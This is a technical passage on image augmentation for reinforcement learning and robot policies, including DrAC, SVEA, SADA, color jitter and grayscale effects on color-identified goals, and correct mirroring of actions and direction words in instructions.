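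Part of the remaining drop in score comes from conflicting training signals, since the reward and the penalty may push the network's weights in different directions. Varied images also make the task harder to learn, even if the variation is harmless. On Heist, a maze game, PPO trained on 15 backgrounds scored 6.53. Ko and Ok got 8.15 on the same backgrounds by first training on one background and then teaching the network to ignore color changes.

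The ExDA method saves a copy of the network once PPO has finished. It then trains the network to match the copy's output for each clean image when given either that image or an altered version of it. Training on the clean images preserves what the agent has learned, and training on the altered ones teaches it to respond to them as it did to the clean ones.

Ko and Ok combined random color changes with random crops on Heist. PPO's training score was 9.2. DrAC, which used both transforms throughout training, scored only 3.53, while ExDA scored 9.14. ExDA also raised the score on new backgrounds from PPO's 5.18 to 7.05. These transforms can therefore improve robustness without the drop in training score seen with DrAC. This doesn't prove that color is irrelevant to Heist, because ExDA explicitly preserves the network's behavior on clean images, including any use of color.

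### Whether DrAC's agents still used color

DrAC may have succeeded with grayscale because color did not matter in those games, so the network could ignore it without scoring lower. Alternatively, the penalty may have been too weak to make the network ignore color that did matter.

The second explanation is plausible because DrAC treats the output on the clean image as a fixed target and trains the output on the altered image to match it. A gray frame doesn't normally occur in a color game, so a flexible network can learn a separate response to it. In the cup task, the network could carry the cup left or right with equal probability when the image is gray, and still go to the red pad when the image has color. The penalty would then be above zero, but as small as possible for a network that still solves the task.

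Ko and Ok's test with a deliberately useless augmentation, which replaced the altered image with a black one, supports this. A policy that met DrAC's condition exactly would respond to every frame as it responds to black, so it would behave the same way everywhere. Yet DrAC, with a weight of 0.1, scored 7.35 on Heist, against 9.2 for PPO. This is far better than its 3.53 with the color changes and crops, which preserve some of the image. On Chaser, however, the black image reduced the score from 5.63 to 1.49. The same penalty can thus do little harm in one game and severe harm in another, and a good score doesn't show that the agent has become invariant.

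Raileanu and colleagues also measured how much their agents' policies changed when only the background changed. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical policies. It averaged 0.25 for PPO, 0.19 for RAD and 0.16 for a version of DrAC that chooses its transform automatically. DrAC reduced the dependence on the background but didn't remove it. The test doesn't show whether the agents still used the colors of the objects.

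A simple experiment could separate the two explanations. Someone would train ordinary PPO on a version of the game that is always gray, with no random augmentation. The ratio error can't occur there, because the same gray image appears in the numerator and the denominator. If this agent does as well as one trained in color, the game doesn't require color. The second step is to run the trained DrAC agent on both color and gray frames. The expected results are:

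| Explanation | PPO trained only on gray images | DrAC agent on color images | DrAC agent on gray images |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game doesn't need color, and the agent ignores it | As good as PPO in color | Good | Good |
| The game needs color, and the agent still uses it | Worse | Good | Worse |
| The game needs color, and the agent has lost it | Worse | Bad | Bad |

The agent in the second row would look fine in an ordinary test, even though its designer had tried to make it ignore a feature it needs. In a mixed case, the game doesn't require color but the agent uses it anyway. PPO trained on gray images would then do well, while the DrAC agent's score would drop on gray frames.

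### Stabilizing Q-learning with SVEA

Algorithms that learn Q-values use training targets that include the network's own prediction for the next state. If a strong transform alters the next image, that prediction may be poor, and the error spreads through later updates.

SVEA, a method from 2021, computes the target *y* from the clean next image. It trains the Q-network on clean and altered versions of the current image together, with the loss

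*½(Q(s, a) − y)² + ½(Q(f(s, ν), a) − y)²*.

The policy trains only on clean images, though "clean" here still includes DrQ's small random shifts. The policy can become less sensitive to the transform because it shares an image encoder with the Q-network.

Tests on Walker Walk, with random convolution as the strong transform, show which parts of this recipe matter. Scores are means over five runs, and the last column gives those for scenes whose colors change at random.

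| Method | Training scene | Random colors |
|---|---|---|
| DrQ with small shifts only | 892 | 520 |
| DrQ with random convolution | 560 | 569 |
| Random convolution on the current image only, with clean targets | 596 | 569 |
| Clean and altered current images, with altered targets | 872 | 605 |
| SVEA: clean and altered current images, with clean targets | 833 | 760 |

Clean targets alone raised the training score only from 560 to 596. Adding clean current images had a much larger effect, even when the targets came from altered images. Clean targets seem to help more with new colors, where they raised the score from 605 to 760, though standard deviations of about 145 make that gain uncertain. In a wider comparison of six transforms on five tasks, SVEA was more stable in all 27 cases where the transform impaired DrQ.

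These results are better evidence of instability than DrAC's recovery, because the test changes the colors directly. SVEA's agent still walked well in recolored scenes, so it didn't depend on the original colors. Random convolution therefore hadn't removed anything the walker needed, and DrQ's drop from 892 to 560 was a failure of training.

### SADA and the limits of stability

SVEA works less well with rotations and large shifts. *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Almuzairee, Hansen and Christensen, 2024) traces this to SVEA's assumption that the encoder can produce the same representation for clean and altered images. A convolutional encoder can learn to ignore color, but its output still changes when the image rotates or moves. SVEA's policy never trains on those changed outputs, so it doesn't learn to respond to them. Even with color changes,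 the policy may not benefit, because the later layers of the Q-network can learn to compensate for the transform while the encoder's output still varies with it.

SADA also trains the policy on altered images. The policy chooses an action from the altered image, and the Q-network evaluates that action using the clean one. The Q-network trains on both versions, with targets from clean images as in SVEA. SADA adds no network parameters or loss terms.

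Almuzairee and colleagues trained agents for a million steps with six strong transforms, including rotations, shifts, random convolution and combinations of these. They tested on 11 control tasks and introduced a benchmark with 12 kinds of visual change, half of them geometric. They report that SADA greatly improves training stability and generalization, while SVEA largely fails with geometric transforms.

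SADA assumes that the clean and altered images have the same Q-values. This is reasonable for a simulated walker, whose actions control its joints and don't change direction when the camera image rotates. It is wrong for the cup task if the transform mirrors the image but leaves the action unchanged. SADA may stabilize training in that case, but the policy still learns to put the cup on the green pad in mirrored images.

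## Color jitter, grayscale and randomized textures

In the cup task, only color marks the correct pad, so a transform that changes color alters the information that identifies the goal. How much of that information it removes depends on the transform and on what else is in the picture.

### What each transform removes

A hue shift rotates every color in the image by the same angle around the color wheel, so a large enough shift turns a red pad green. White, gray and black have no hue and don't change, so hue jitter of any strength would be harmless if the pads were black and white.

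A saturation change makes colors paler or more vivid by mixing each color with the gray of the same brightness:

*new color = s · old color + (1 − s) · gray*

At *s* = 1 the image stays the same, and at *s* = 0 it becomes gray. Two equally bright pads become the same gray at *s* = 0, so the jitter multiplies the difference between their colors by *s*. If training draws *s* from between 0.6 and 1.4, the pads keep at least 60% of their difference, and red never turns into green. Saturation jitter is therefore fairly safe for this task as long as *s* stays well above zero.

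Full grayscale removes hue and saturation but can leave a brightness cue. The usual conversion adds 29.9% of a pixel's red value, 58.7% of its green value and 11.4% of its blue value. On a scale from 0 to 255, pure red becomes 76 and pure green becomes 150, so a network trained only on gray images could learn to go to the darker pad. That rule fails with a darker green pad, because a green value of 130 also becomes 76. The rule is even less reliable with the wrist camera, where a dimmer lamp can make a green pad look as dark as a red one.

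Random convolution can do more damage than a hue shift. It replaces each pixel with random weighted sums of the red, green and blue values in and around it. Inside an area of uniform color, this is the same as multiplying the color by a random 3-by-3 matrix, and the same matrix applies across the whole image. The new color of a pure red pad is the matrix's first column, and that of a pure green pad is the second.

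The two columns almost always differ, so the image still shows two pads of different colors. But if the random weights for red and green come from the same distribution, a matrix that turns red into purple and green into yellow is exactly as likely as one that does the reverse. If everything else in the picture is white or gray, nothing in the altered image shows which pad was red, and a policy given only such images can identify it no better than chance. A hue shift preserves more information because it keeps the red pad's hue 120 degrees behind the green pad's.

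A network could in principle use the wooden table to identify the red pad. Brown contains more red than green, so the table's new color contains more of the red pad's new color than of the green pad's. But this rule is much harder to learn than "red", and it doesn't work for the wrist camera, whose images show only the pad.

### Measurements on photographs

These are limits on what the altered images contain. In 2021 and 2022, two research groups measured how much color information remains in networks trained on such images.

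In *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained image encoders using SimSiam with color jitter of several strengths. SimSiam, which needs no labels, alters each photograph in two ways and trains the network to predict the representation of one version from that of the other. With an optimal predictor, the expected loss equals the variance of the representation across altered versions of the same photograph. Color jitter changes hue, so any part of the representation that varies with hue adds to this variance, and training tends to remove that part.

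To measure how much color information remained, the researchers summarized each photograph's colors in a histogram and estimated the mutual information between the histogram and the representation, which is how much can be learned about one from the other. It fell as the jitter grew stronger. They also froze the encoders and trained simple classifiers on the output to recognize flowers and dishes of food, and accuracy fell on both. This experiment had no comparison dataset where color matters little, so it doesn't rule out that strong jitter made the representations worse in general.

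In *Planckian Jitter*, Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022) trained encoders with SimSiam on CIFAR-100, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs of 100 kinds of things. They then tested the frozen encoders on CIFAR-100, where color plays a minor role, and on Flowers-102, a set of photographs of 102 kinds of flowers, which they shrank to the same size.

| Color augmentation during training | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Accuracy on Flowers-102 |
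|---|---|---|
| None | 41.93% | 36.47% |
| Hue and saturation | 32.46% | 39.11% |
| Brightness and contrast | 31.78% | 41.96% |
| Hue, saturation, brightness and contrast | 41.96% | 36.96% |
| The same four plus random grayscale (the usual default) | 59.93% | 30.00% |
| Planckian Jitter | 47.31% | 42.75% |

The default combination was by far the best for CIFAR-100 and the worst for flowers. Removing all color augmentation raised accuracy on flowers by 6.47 percentage points. (In one sentence, Zini and colleagues credit the removal with 12.75 points, but according to their own table that is the gain from switching to Planckian Jitter.)

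Without random grayscale, the other four changes in the default color augmentation gave almost the same accuracy as no color augmentation. Adding grayscale raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 18 points and lowered it on flowers by 7. One likely reason grayscale matters more than the other changes is that SimSiam compares two altered versions of each photograph. If each version has a 20% chance of turning gray, at least one is gray in 36% of pairs, and the network can't match those pairs by hue. Hue jitter preserves more color information, such as which parts of the photograph share a color.

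The smaller differences in the table are harder to interpret. Hue and saturation jitter alone gave better results on flowers than no color augmentation, which would be surprising if the jitter's only effect were to remove color information. The researchers report training with one fixed random seed, so a gap of two or three points could be noise.

They also measured how much individual neurons depend on color. For each neuron in the last layer, they converted the image patches that activated it most to gray and calculated how much of its response was lost. They counted a neuron as highly color-selective if it lost more than 25% of its response and as practically colorblind if it lost less than 10%. The default augmentation left far fewer color-sensitive neurons than the alternatives, and removing random grayscale restored many of them.

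Planckian Jitter replaces arbitrary hue shifts with the colors of realistic light. It samples a temperature between 3,000 and 15,000 kelvin, computes the color of the light that an ideal glowing body emits at that temperature, and multiplies the image's red, green and blue values to match. It then varies brightness and contrast. This is safe for the cup task because a pure red pad has no green or blue to multiply, so it stays pure red under every such light, and a pure green pad stays green.

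Planckian Jitter also prepared networks for changes in lighting, its intended purpose, better than the arbitrary color changes of default jitter. Zini and colleagues simulated lamps of different colors on test photographs of birds, vegetables and fruit. The network trained with Planckian Jitter had stable accuracy between 4,000 and 14,000 kelvin, while the accuracy of the network trained with default jitter fell as the light moved away from white.

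Default jitter no longer hurt flower recognition when the photographs were larger. At 224 by 224 pixels, with encoders trained on the much bigger ImageNet collection, default jitter scored 93.16% on Flowers-102 and Planckian Jitter scored 90.29%. Default jitter also did slightly better on vegetables and fruit. Planckian Jitter led by about 2 points on birds and 6 on surface textures, and the two were nearly tied on photographs of social events. The researchers suggest that shape and texture identify most flowers once the image is sharp enough, so color adds little.

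Losing color therefore does the most harm when no other cue can replace it. In the cup task, the pads have the same shape and size, so a sharper camera wouldn't help distinguish them.

Another result indicates that the two kinds of jitter preserve different information. Joining the representations of a default network and a Planckian one raised accuracy on surface textures to 80.49%, compared with 73.47% for a representation of the same length made from two default networks.

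These encoders all learned without labels, but Lee and colleagues argue that supervised training loses the same information, because it assigns one label to every altered version of an image. Their evidence is indirect. They added a second training task, predicting how the crop and color settings of two altered versions differed, which required the network to retain information about both. For a supervised network trained on 100 ImageNet classes, this raised accuracy on flowers from 76.09% to 78.22%. The gain is modest, and part of it may come from information about position.

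### Mixed results for robot policies

Robot policies learn from recorded actions or rewards, which can train them to retain color. Label-free encoders lack this training signal. But in most robot experiments with color jitter, color doesn't identify the target. These experiments test whether jitter helps a policy cope with new surroundings, and the results are mixed.

In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained policies by imitation and then changed one aspect of the scene at a time, such as the lighting, the table's texture or the camera position. They used a real robot and Factor World, a set of 19 simulated tasks they built for such tests. They compared random crops with a "photometric distortion" that changes brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, and applies cutout and noise.

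The distortion helped the real robot handle new table textures and the simulated robot handle new textures on objects, tables and backgrounds. Random crops helped the real robot handle several kinds of change, most of all new camera positions and table textures. The researchers were surprised that crops helped with table textures, since cropping doesn't alter texture.

*Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) later gave a less favorable account of the same experiments. The researchers left color jitter out of their main simulations because, they write, it had reduced overall generalization in the Factor World experiments, except when the training scenes varied very little. Three of the paper's five authors had also worked on Factor World, so they presumably knew the results well.

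Both accounts can be true, because the distortion may have helped with new textures but hurt enough with other changes, such as new camera positions, to lower the overall average. It is unclear how much of any loss came from color, because the distortion also included cutout and noise. The evidence that color jitter reduces generalization is therefore weak.

Gao and colleagues added color jitter to small random shifts on a simulated pick-and-place task and trained with five random seeds. Success improved slightly overall, and the ranking of their methods for collecting training data stayed about the same.

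In the simulated pick-and-place task, the robot had to bring the block to the goal whatever the block's texture, so jitter couldn't erase the goal. The reported loss and the later gain are therefore weak evidence about the cup task. Gao and colleagues describe visual factors in general as ones "that a policy should be mostly invariant to". This is reasonable for their real-robot task of putting a fork in a container, but it would be wrong if the scene held a pink bowl and a blue bowl and the instruction named one of them.

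Some instructions in the real-robot experiments by Xie and colleagues contained color words. The objects to pick up included a blue chip bag and a green jalapeño chip bag. But the reported success rates are averages over all the objects, so we can't tell from them whether the distortion caused the robot to confuse the bags. The printing on the bags may also have differed, which would have given the policy a second cue.

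### The case for relying on shape

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) add color jitter when training RoboBERT, a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. They want the policy to rely less on color because, they argue, edges, contours, shapes and textures carry more information about the task than color or illumination do.

Their results on the CALVIN benchmark support this. CALVIN is a simulated tabletop environment in which the robot receives five instructions in a row, and the score is the average number it completes before failing. The researchers trained the model on three versions of the environment and tested it on an unseen fourth.

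| Augmentation | Average number of tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 3.00 |
| Black and white pixel noise | 3.22 |
| Random translation | 2.75 |
| Color jitter | 3.65 |
| Mixing pairs of demonstrations | 3.23 |
| All four | 3.52 |
| All except translation | 3.79 |

Color jitter gave the largest gain of any single augmentation. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the training and test environments often differ in color, so a policy that relies on shape transfers better. They add that jitter helps "except for tasks where color is essential".

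The cup task is such an exception, even though their general claim may hold for it. Suppose the red pad is on the left in half of the trials. To choose a pad, the robot needs one bit of information, left or right, and only color supplies it, because an image reduced to its edges shows two identical squares. Edges carry most of the information the robot needs, including where the cup is, how to grip it and where each pad begins, but a robot that uses only edges will choose the wrong pad half of the time.

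The average training error can hide this failure. A colorblind policy can match the recorded movements perfectly while the arm reaches for the cup and lifts it. It makes mistakes only when the arm then has to turn toward one of the pads.

An average benchmark score can also hide this problem. Suppose one task in ten depends on color, and jitter lowers success on those tasks from 80% to 40% but raises it on the others from 80% to 90%. Overall success then rises from 80% to 85%, and a designer who looks only at that number will keep the jitter. Wang and colleagues tuned the strength of their augmentations using trial results and don't report separate scores for instructions that name a color.

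They also used strong jitter, reporting a strength of 0.4 for hue, saturation and brightness. If the hue setting follows the usual scale, it allows shifts of up to 144 degrees, enough to turn a green pad fully red. The smallest settings among the robot policies described earlier were a tenth of that.

### Repainting the table and repainting the target

Randomizing surfaces in a simulator affects the policy differently depending on which surfaces change and whether the reward or instruction changes with them.

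| What the simulator repaints | What counts as success | What the policy can learn about color |
|---|---|---|
| The table and walls | The cup is on the red pad | Red marks the goal, and the color of the surroundings is irrelevant |
| The pads as well, without updating the reward | The cup is on the pad that was originally red | Color is useless |
| The pads as well, with a matching update | The cup is on whichever pad is red now | "Red" covers many shades and textures |

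Repainting only the table meets the condition on Q-values, because the table's color doesn't change the value of carrying the cup left or right. The one practical risk is that a random texture will match the red pad and hide its outline.

The second row describes an easy mistake. The reward code for the cup task may check only whether the cup rests on pad 1, which was red when the designer built the scene. If the simulator then gives both pads random colors in every episode, the reward still depends on pad 1, but color no longer predicts success. Position doesn't predict it either, because the pads swap places. The best possible policy therefore succeeds in half of the trials.

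The same random colors are useful if the designer recomputes the reward or the instruction after repainting. Each episode then shows the policy a newly colored pair of pads and correctly indicates which one is the goal. The shades can vary widely as long as a person would still call one pad red and the other green.

Random lighting changes the colors of the pads and the table together, much as color jitter does, but a simulator can limit it to colors that real lamps produce. Red and green remain easy to tell apart under ordinary warm or cool light, but a red pad looks almost black under strongly green light.

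There is good reason to randomize the textures of work surfaces and objects as well as the background. Xie and colleagues put patterned paper on the wall behind a real robot's workspace, then put the same paper on the work surface. The robot's success rate was 91.7% in the original scene, 88.9% with the new background and 52.8% with the new table surface. In Factor World, new object textures were about as hard for the policies as new camera positions, which were one of the two hardest changes both on the real robot and in simulation.

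Varied training scenes solved much of this problem. In simulation, the researchers drew the textures of tables, floors and objects from a set of images and from random colors. With five training environments, a single change lowered the success rate by up to about 40 percentage points. With 100, every drop was below 10 points. The surfaces that benefit most from variation are therefore those closest to the task, which are also the ones whose color an instruction is most likely to mention.

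### Color-named targets in a current system

The *MolmoB0T* simulator varies the color of the lights. The training images also go through color jitter, random grayscale, blur, sharpening and posterization, which reduces the number of color levels. The researchers don't give the strength or probability of any of these.

The task of choosing a receptacle by color acts as a counterweight. Its instruction names the target's actual color, so the instruction and the image always agree. This task makes up about 2% of the tabletop arm's episodes but 15% of the training samples.

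The main model's vision encoder comes from an earlier model and stays frozen. Jitter and grayscale can therefore train the later layers to ignore color, but they can't remove it from the encoder's output.

The published scores suggest that those layers still use color well. Comparing them with scores on ordinary placing, where the robot puts an object into a receptacle that the instruction doesn't identify by color alone, is more informative than using the 50% limit for a colorblind policy, because the comparison accounts for clumsy handling. A policy that chose at random between two receptacles should succeed about half as often as it does on ordinary placing.

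| Model | Ordinary placing | Placing by color | Expected if the model guessed the color |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot (main model) | 57.7% | 60.0% | About 29% |
| MolmoBot-Pi0 | 38.2% | 40.0% | About 19% |

Both models did about as well when they had to choose by color as on ordinary placing. Clumsy handling is therefore a more likely cause of MolmoBot-Pi0's failures than guessing, even though its 40% score is below the 50% limit. The two tasks used different rendering software, and ordinary placing had the less familiar one. This difference probably doesn't explain the similar scores, since the same switch lowered the main model's score on a picking task only from 66.8% to 64.0%.

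The trials on real robots also included color words, though they weren't designed to isolate color. In one room, a blue mug, a copper mug and a timer stood on the table. In 12 trials the instruction named one of the mugs, and the main model succeeded in 10. A policy that picked a mug at random would do that well only about 2% of the time, even with perfect handling. The mugs may also have differed in shape or shine, so the model didn't necessarily tell them apart by color.

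In the kitchen trials, the robot chose between a brown bowl and a black one. The brown bowl was the target in 27 of 30 trials, so a policy with a fixed preference for it would have scored well. The black bowl was the target in the other three, all on a cluttered table. The main model failed those three trials, but it also failed all three trials on the cluttered table where the brown bowl was the target, so color may not have been the problem. A version of the model that sees only the current frame succeeded on the cluttered table in all three trials with the brown bowl as the target and in one of three with the black bowl. This fits a preference for brown, but three trials per bowl are too few to establish one.

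*MolmoB0T* reports no training run without the color augmentations and none without the color task, so it does not show whether the policy would have kept using color without that task or scored higher without the jitter.

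## Flips, rotations and the meaning of left and right

A horizontal flip swaps left and right but keeps colors the same. A red pad stays red in the mirrored image, but a robot arm has to move the other way to reach it. This can go wrong in three ways. The designer may mirror the image but keep the original action, or mirror both but leave the word "left" unchanged in the instruction. Even if the image, action and instruction all agree, the mirrored scene may follow rules that don't hold in the real world, such as traffic keeping to the other side of the road.

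### A mirrored image with the old action

Suppose the arm in the overhead picture has only two actions, carrying the cup left and carrying it right. Ignoring discounting, the true Q-values are:

| Picture | Q-value of "left" | Q-value of "right" |
|---|---|---|
| Red pad on the left | 1 | 0 |
| Its mirror image, with the red pad on the right | 0 | 1 |

Flipping the picture swaps the correct Q-values for "left" and "right", but an augmentation that keeps the old target trains the network to output 1 for "left" on the mirrored picture. The pads swap places from trial to trial, so the same picture also appears in ordinary trials, where the target for "left" is 0.

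A network that is invariant to flips must give "left" the same value in both pictures. If the two layouts are equally common, the best estimate is the average, 0.5, as with the reward model that ignored hue. "Right" also gets 0.5, so the agent can only guess between them.

An ordinary network can treat the two pictures differently, so the result depends on the probability *p* of a flip. Among training pictures with the red pad on the left, a fraction 1 − *p* are originals with a target of 1 for "left", and a fraction *p* are flipped copies with a target of 0. The best prediction is therefore 1 − *p* for "left" and *p* for "right". At *p* = 0.25, the values are 0.75 and 0.25, which are wrong but still send the cup to the red pad. At *p* = 0.5, a common setting, the values are equal, and the ordinary network does no better than an invariant one.

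Training error doesn't always reveal the problem. If the red pad was on the left in every recorded trial, every original and every flipped copy would have the target "carry left". A network could fit this data perfectly by always going left, but it would fail whenever the red pad was on the right.

In imitation learning, the effect of flipping images depends on how the policy represents movements. Suppose the recorded movements are 15 centimeters to the left or right, and the policy outputs a single distance that minimizes squared error. With half of the images flipped, the best output is the average of the two movements, zero, so the arm puts the cup down between the pads. A policy that outputs a probability for each movement would instead pick a pad at random.

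The same flip doesn't harm a network that estimates only how good a scene is. If the arm can reach both sides equally well, the best achievable reward is 1 in either picture. So for flips in this task, DrAC's penalty on the value function would be appropriate, but its penalty on the policy would not.

Rotations cause the same problem with more directions. Suppose the red pad can lie on any of the four sides of the cup, and the arm can move in four directions. Rotating one picture by quarter turns then produces four versions, each with a different correct direction. A network invariant to quarter turns gives every direction a value of 0.25.

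### Mirroring the action as well

The repair is to mirror the action along with the image. If *F* stands for the flip, the new target follows the rule

*Q(F(s), F(a)) = Q(s, a)*.

When *s* is the picture with the red pad on the left and *a* is "left", the rule correctly assigns a value of 1 to "right" in the mirrored picture. Flipped copies now agree with the ordinary trials at any flip rate. They also add information because, by the equivariance described earlier, a trial with the red pad on one side shows the network what to do when the pad is on the other.

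When a real arm's movements are flipped left to right, the sideways part of each movement changes sign, while the forward and vertical parts stay the same. The effect on rotations is less obvious, but a head in a mirror illustrates it. Nodding looks the same, while turning left becomes turning right, and tilting toward one shoulder becomes tilting toward the other.

*Green-VLA* (2026) applies these rules to recordings of a humanoid robot. It swaps the movements of the left and right limbs and reverses the relevant turning and tilting angles of the torso, neck and arms. It flips the head camera's image, and it both flips and swaps the images from the two wrist cameras. Because mirroring turns a left-hand movement into a right-hand one, the flipped left-wrist image has to go to the network's right-wrist input. *Green-VLA* also swaps the words "left" and "right" in the task description.

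If a robot records joint angles, these must be converted too. On one robot, a positive elbow angle might bend both arms outward, while on another it might bend one arm outward and the other inward. *RoboSTD* (2026), which transfers skills from one arm to the other, therefore uses a platform-specific sign matrix to convert one arm's joint angles into the other's. A single wrong sign would produce a movement that doesn't match the mirrored image.

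In *AlphaNav*, Karim, Tabassum and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to follow written directions through buildings, using mirrored copies for half of the training examples. They point out that mirroring is exact only if the camera's optical center lies on the middle column of the image, as it does in all of their training images.

Suppose the image is 256 pixels wide and covers about 90 degrees, but the optical center is at column 138 instead of 128. A doorway straight ahead appears at column 138, and the flip moves it to column 118. The action is still "go straight", because it has no sideways part to reverse. But column 118 is about 9 degrees to the left of straight ahead, so the mirrored sample trains the robot to miss the doorway.

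*Green-VLA* adds a mirrored copy of each episode to the training data and also plays some episodes backward when the task is physically reversible. Together, the two methods turn 48 hours of recordings into 167. Mirroring alone can account for only about 48 of the 119 added hours.

*SiMDex* (2026) randomly mirrors human demonstrations to balance left- and right-hand use. People in the demonstrations mostly use their right hands, which would leave few examples for a robot's left hand. Each mirrored demonstration replaces the original, so the dataset stays the same size.

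### Instructions that name a side

Mirroring the action can create a new error if the instruction names a side. Suppose both pads are red and the instruction is "put the cup on the left pad". In the original recording, the arm moves left. After the designer mirrors the image and the action, the arm moves right, but the instruction still contains the word "left".

Mirroring only the image would have been harmless for this instruction, because the two pads look alike and the arm still moves left when instructed to. The next table compares the two tasks.

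| What the designer mirrors | "Put the cup on the red pad" (one red, one green) | "Put the cup on the left pad" (both red) |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | Wrong: the arm goes to the green pad | Correct |
| Image and action | Correct | Wrong: the arm goes to the right pad |
| Image, action and the words "left" and "right" | Correct | Correct |

A designer who tests the augmentation on only one of these tasks could therefore choose a rule that breaks the other.

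In *SIGMA*, Zhuang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this mismatch occurred in their training data. Their model analyzes image edits rather than performing control. It takes an original photograph, an edited version and the editing instruction, and marks the pixels that the edit changed. During training, they flipped both photographs and the correct answer together with a probability of 50%, but left the instruction unchanged.

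Across four collections of edited images, 5.728% of the samples had an instruction that a flip could make wrong. At a 50% flip rate, the instruction and image could mismatch in about 2.9% of all training samples. The researchers retrained the model without flipping those samples and compared its output with hand-marked pixels. The test used 1,500 image pairs from each collection. The scores below are F1, which combines how many of the pixels the model marks are correct with how many of the edited pixels it finds.

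| Image collection | Flip every kind of sample | Skip flips when the instruction names a side |
|---|---|---|
| AnyEdit | 77.35% | 78.66% |
| CrispEdit-2M | 72.05% | 72.62% |

Scores rose for 10 of the 11 types of edit in AnyEdit and 4 of the 5 in CrispEdit-2M. They fell only for background changes, by 0.79 and 0.44 points respectively. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that skipping the flips removes a real mismatch. The gains across most types of edit support this, but the researchers give only one score for each version of the model and don't measure how much scores vary between training runs.

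The overall rate of 2.9% also understates the problem for instructions that name a side, because half of them name the wrong one. The word "left" is then as likely to accompany an object on the right as one on the left, so it carries no information about the side. The damage to *SIGMA* was probably small because the model can also find an edit by comparing the two photographs, whereas a robot choosing between two identical pads can rely only on the word.

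### Swapping direction words in a navigation task

Direction words are far more common in navigation. Karim and colleagues found that 50,496 of their 57,513 training instructions (87.8%) contained at least one. If they had mirrored half of the images and actions without changing the text, about 44% of the instructions would have contained a wrong direction.

Their robot predicts a bearing, the angle between the way it is facing and the way it should go. Positive angles point left. The mirror rule has three parts:

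- It flips the current camera image and the eight earlier images that the robot keeps as a memory, and it moves any position marked in the image to the matching column on the other side.
- It reverses the sign of the bearing, so that a turn of 45 degrees to the left becomes a turn of 45 degrees to the right.
- It exchanges "left" and "right" in the instruction wherever they refer to a direction.

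Swapping "left" and "right" in an instruction to match a mirrored building requires some understanding of the sentence. In "stop right before the door", "right" means "immediately". The robot should still do this in the mirrored building, so the word should not change. Swapping it would produce "stop left before the door", which is ungrammatical and might lead the network to look for something on the left. "Left" should also stay unchanged in "the chair someone left in the hall", where it is a verb.

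Karim and colleagues also leave compass words unchanged. A true mirror image would reverse some compass directions, and which ones would depend on which way the robot was facing. This probably matters little here, because the robot has no compass and can't easily connect "north" with anything in the image.

To check the rule, they applied the swap twice to every instruction. Two swaps should restore the original text, just as two flips restore an image. This worked for all but one of the instructions with direction words. The exception contained the misspelling "leFt", which came back with a lowercase "f".

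The check is useful for finding text that the swap damages, but it can't confirm that the swap was correct. A program that wrongly changed "right before the door" to "left before the door" would reverse the error on the second swap and pass the check, as would a program that changed nothing. Someone still has to read a sample of the mirrored instructions alongside the mirrored routes.

It is unclear how much mirroring helped this robot, because every model except the baseline used it, and the baseline also had less training data and fewer training steps. Karim and colleagues separately tested a related augmentation that rotates the robot's starting direction. When the robot has to turn at least 45 degrees to face the original way, the augmentation adds "Turn left", "Turn right" or "Turn around" to the start of the instruction, so the instruction remains correct.

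The augmentation raised the success rate from 39.4% to 43.0% in buildings the robot hadn't seen. When the robot started facing more than 90 degrees away from the route, the gain was 4.6 percentage points (95% interval 1.2 to 8.7). These figures come from one training run of each version. The augmented robot's first turn also followed the direction words less often in a word-swap test.

### Directions hidden in an answer

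Swapping words is harder when the question and answer together give the direction. Suppose a photograph is paired with the question "Is the cup to the left of the laptop?" and the answer "Yes". For the mirrored photograph, a designer can change the question to "Is the cup to the right of the laptop?" and keep "Yes", or keep the question and change the answer to "No". Either change alone gives a correct pair, but making both gives a wrong one.

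In *SVQA-R1*, Wang and Ling (2025) describe related errors in preparing training data for a model that answers spatial questions. They asked GPT-4o to rewrite questions and answers for mirrored images. It often swapped "left" and "right" without working out how the objects were arranged, and many of the resulting pairs were inconsistent. After the researchers added an instruction to check each answer against the mirrored image, most pairs were correct. They don't give an error rate for either prompt.

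Errors in the mirrored pairs can also affect training on the original images. Wang and Ling's method compares the average reward on the original and mirrored versions, then lowers the reward for good answers on the version with the higher average. If the mirrored pair has a wrong reference answer, a model that understands both images will score badly on the mirrored one. The method may then lower the model's reward for answering the original question correctly.

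### Scenes without a true mirror image

Even if the image, action and words all match, a mirrored sample can be wrong because the world isn't symmetric. For example, an ordinary jar lid opens counterclockwise, but in a mirrored demonstration the hand turns it clockwise, which would tighten a real lid. A plain jar looks almost the same in a mirror, so the network has little evidence that the threads are reversed. Swapping "left" and "right" doesn't help, because the instruction "open the jar" contains neither word.

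Writing can cause the same problem. Suppose two pads are labeled "b" and "d", and the instruction is "put the cup on pad b". In many fonts, the mirror image of "b" is "d", so the mirrored action puts the cup on a pad that now appears to be labeled "d". Most writing is less ambiguous when mirrored. A backward street sign, for example, doesn't look like another real sign, so training on it is an extrinsic transform in the earlier terms and may do little harm.

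Whether a turning car must give way depends on which side of the road traffic keeps to. Where traffic keeps to the right, a car turning left has to give way to oncoming traffic, but a car turning right doesn't cross the oncoming lane. A mirrored recording of a right turn shows a left turn without giving way, which is safe in the mirrored scene because traffic there keeps to the left. A policy can learn both sets of rules if it detects which side the traffic is on. Otherwise, it may turn left in front of an oncoming car on a real road.

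The robot can also be asymmetric. Suppose a one-armed robot stands at the right end of the table, 30 centimeters from the right pad and 80 centimeters from the left pad, and its arm can reach 70 centimeters. A recording in which it puts the cup on the right pad earns a reward of 1. Mirroring the recording gives the same reward to a movement toward the left pad, but the arm can't reach that pad, so the movement's true Q-value is 0.

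*Parse-Augment-Distill* (2025) generates new two-armed demonstrations from a single human video by moving the objects to new positions. If an object ends up out of reach of the hand that originally handled it, the method can reflect the movement across the robot's plane of symmetry and assign the object to the other hand.

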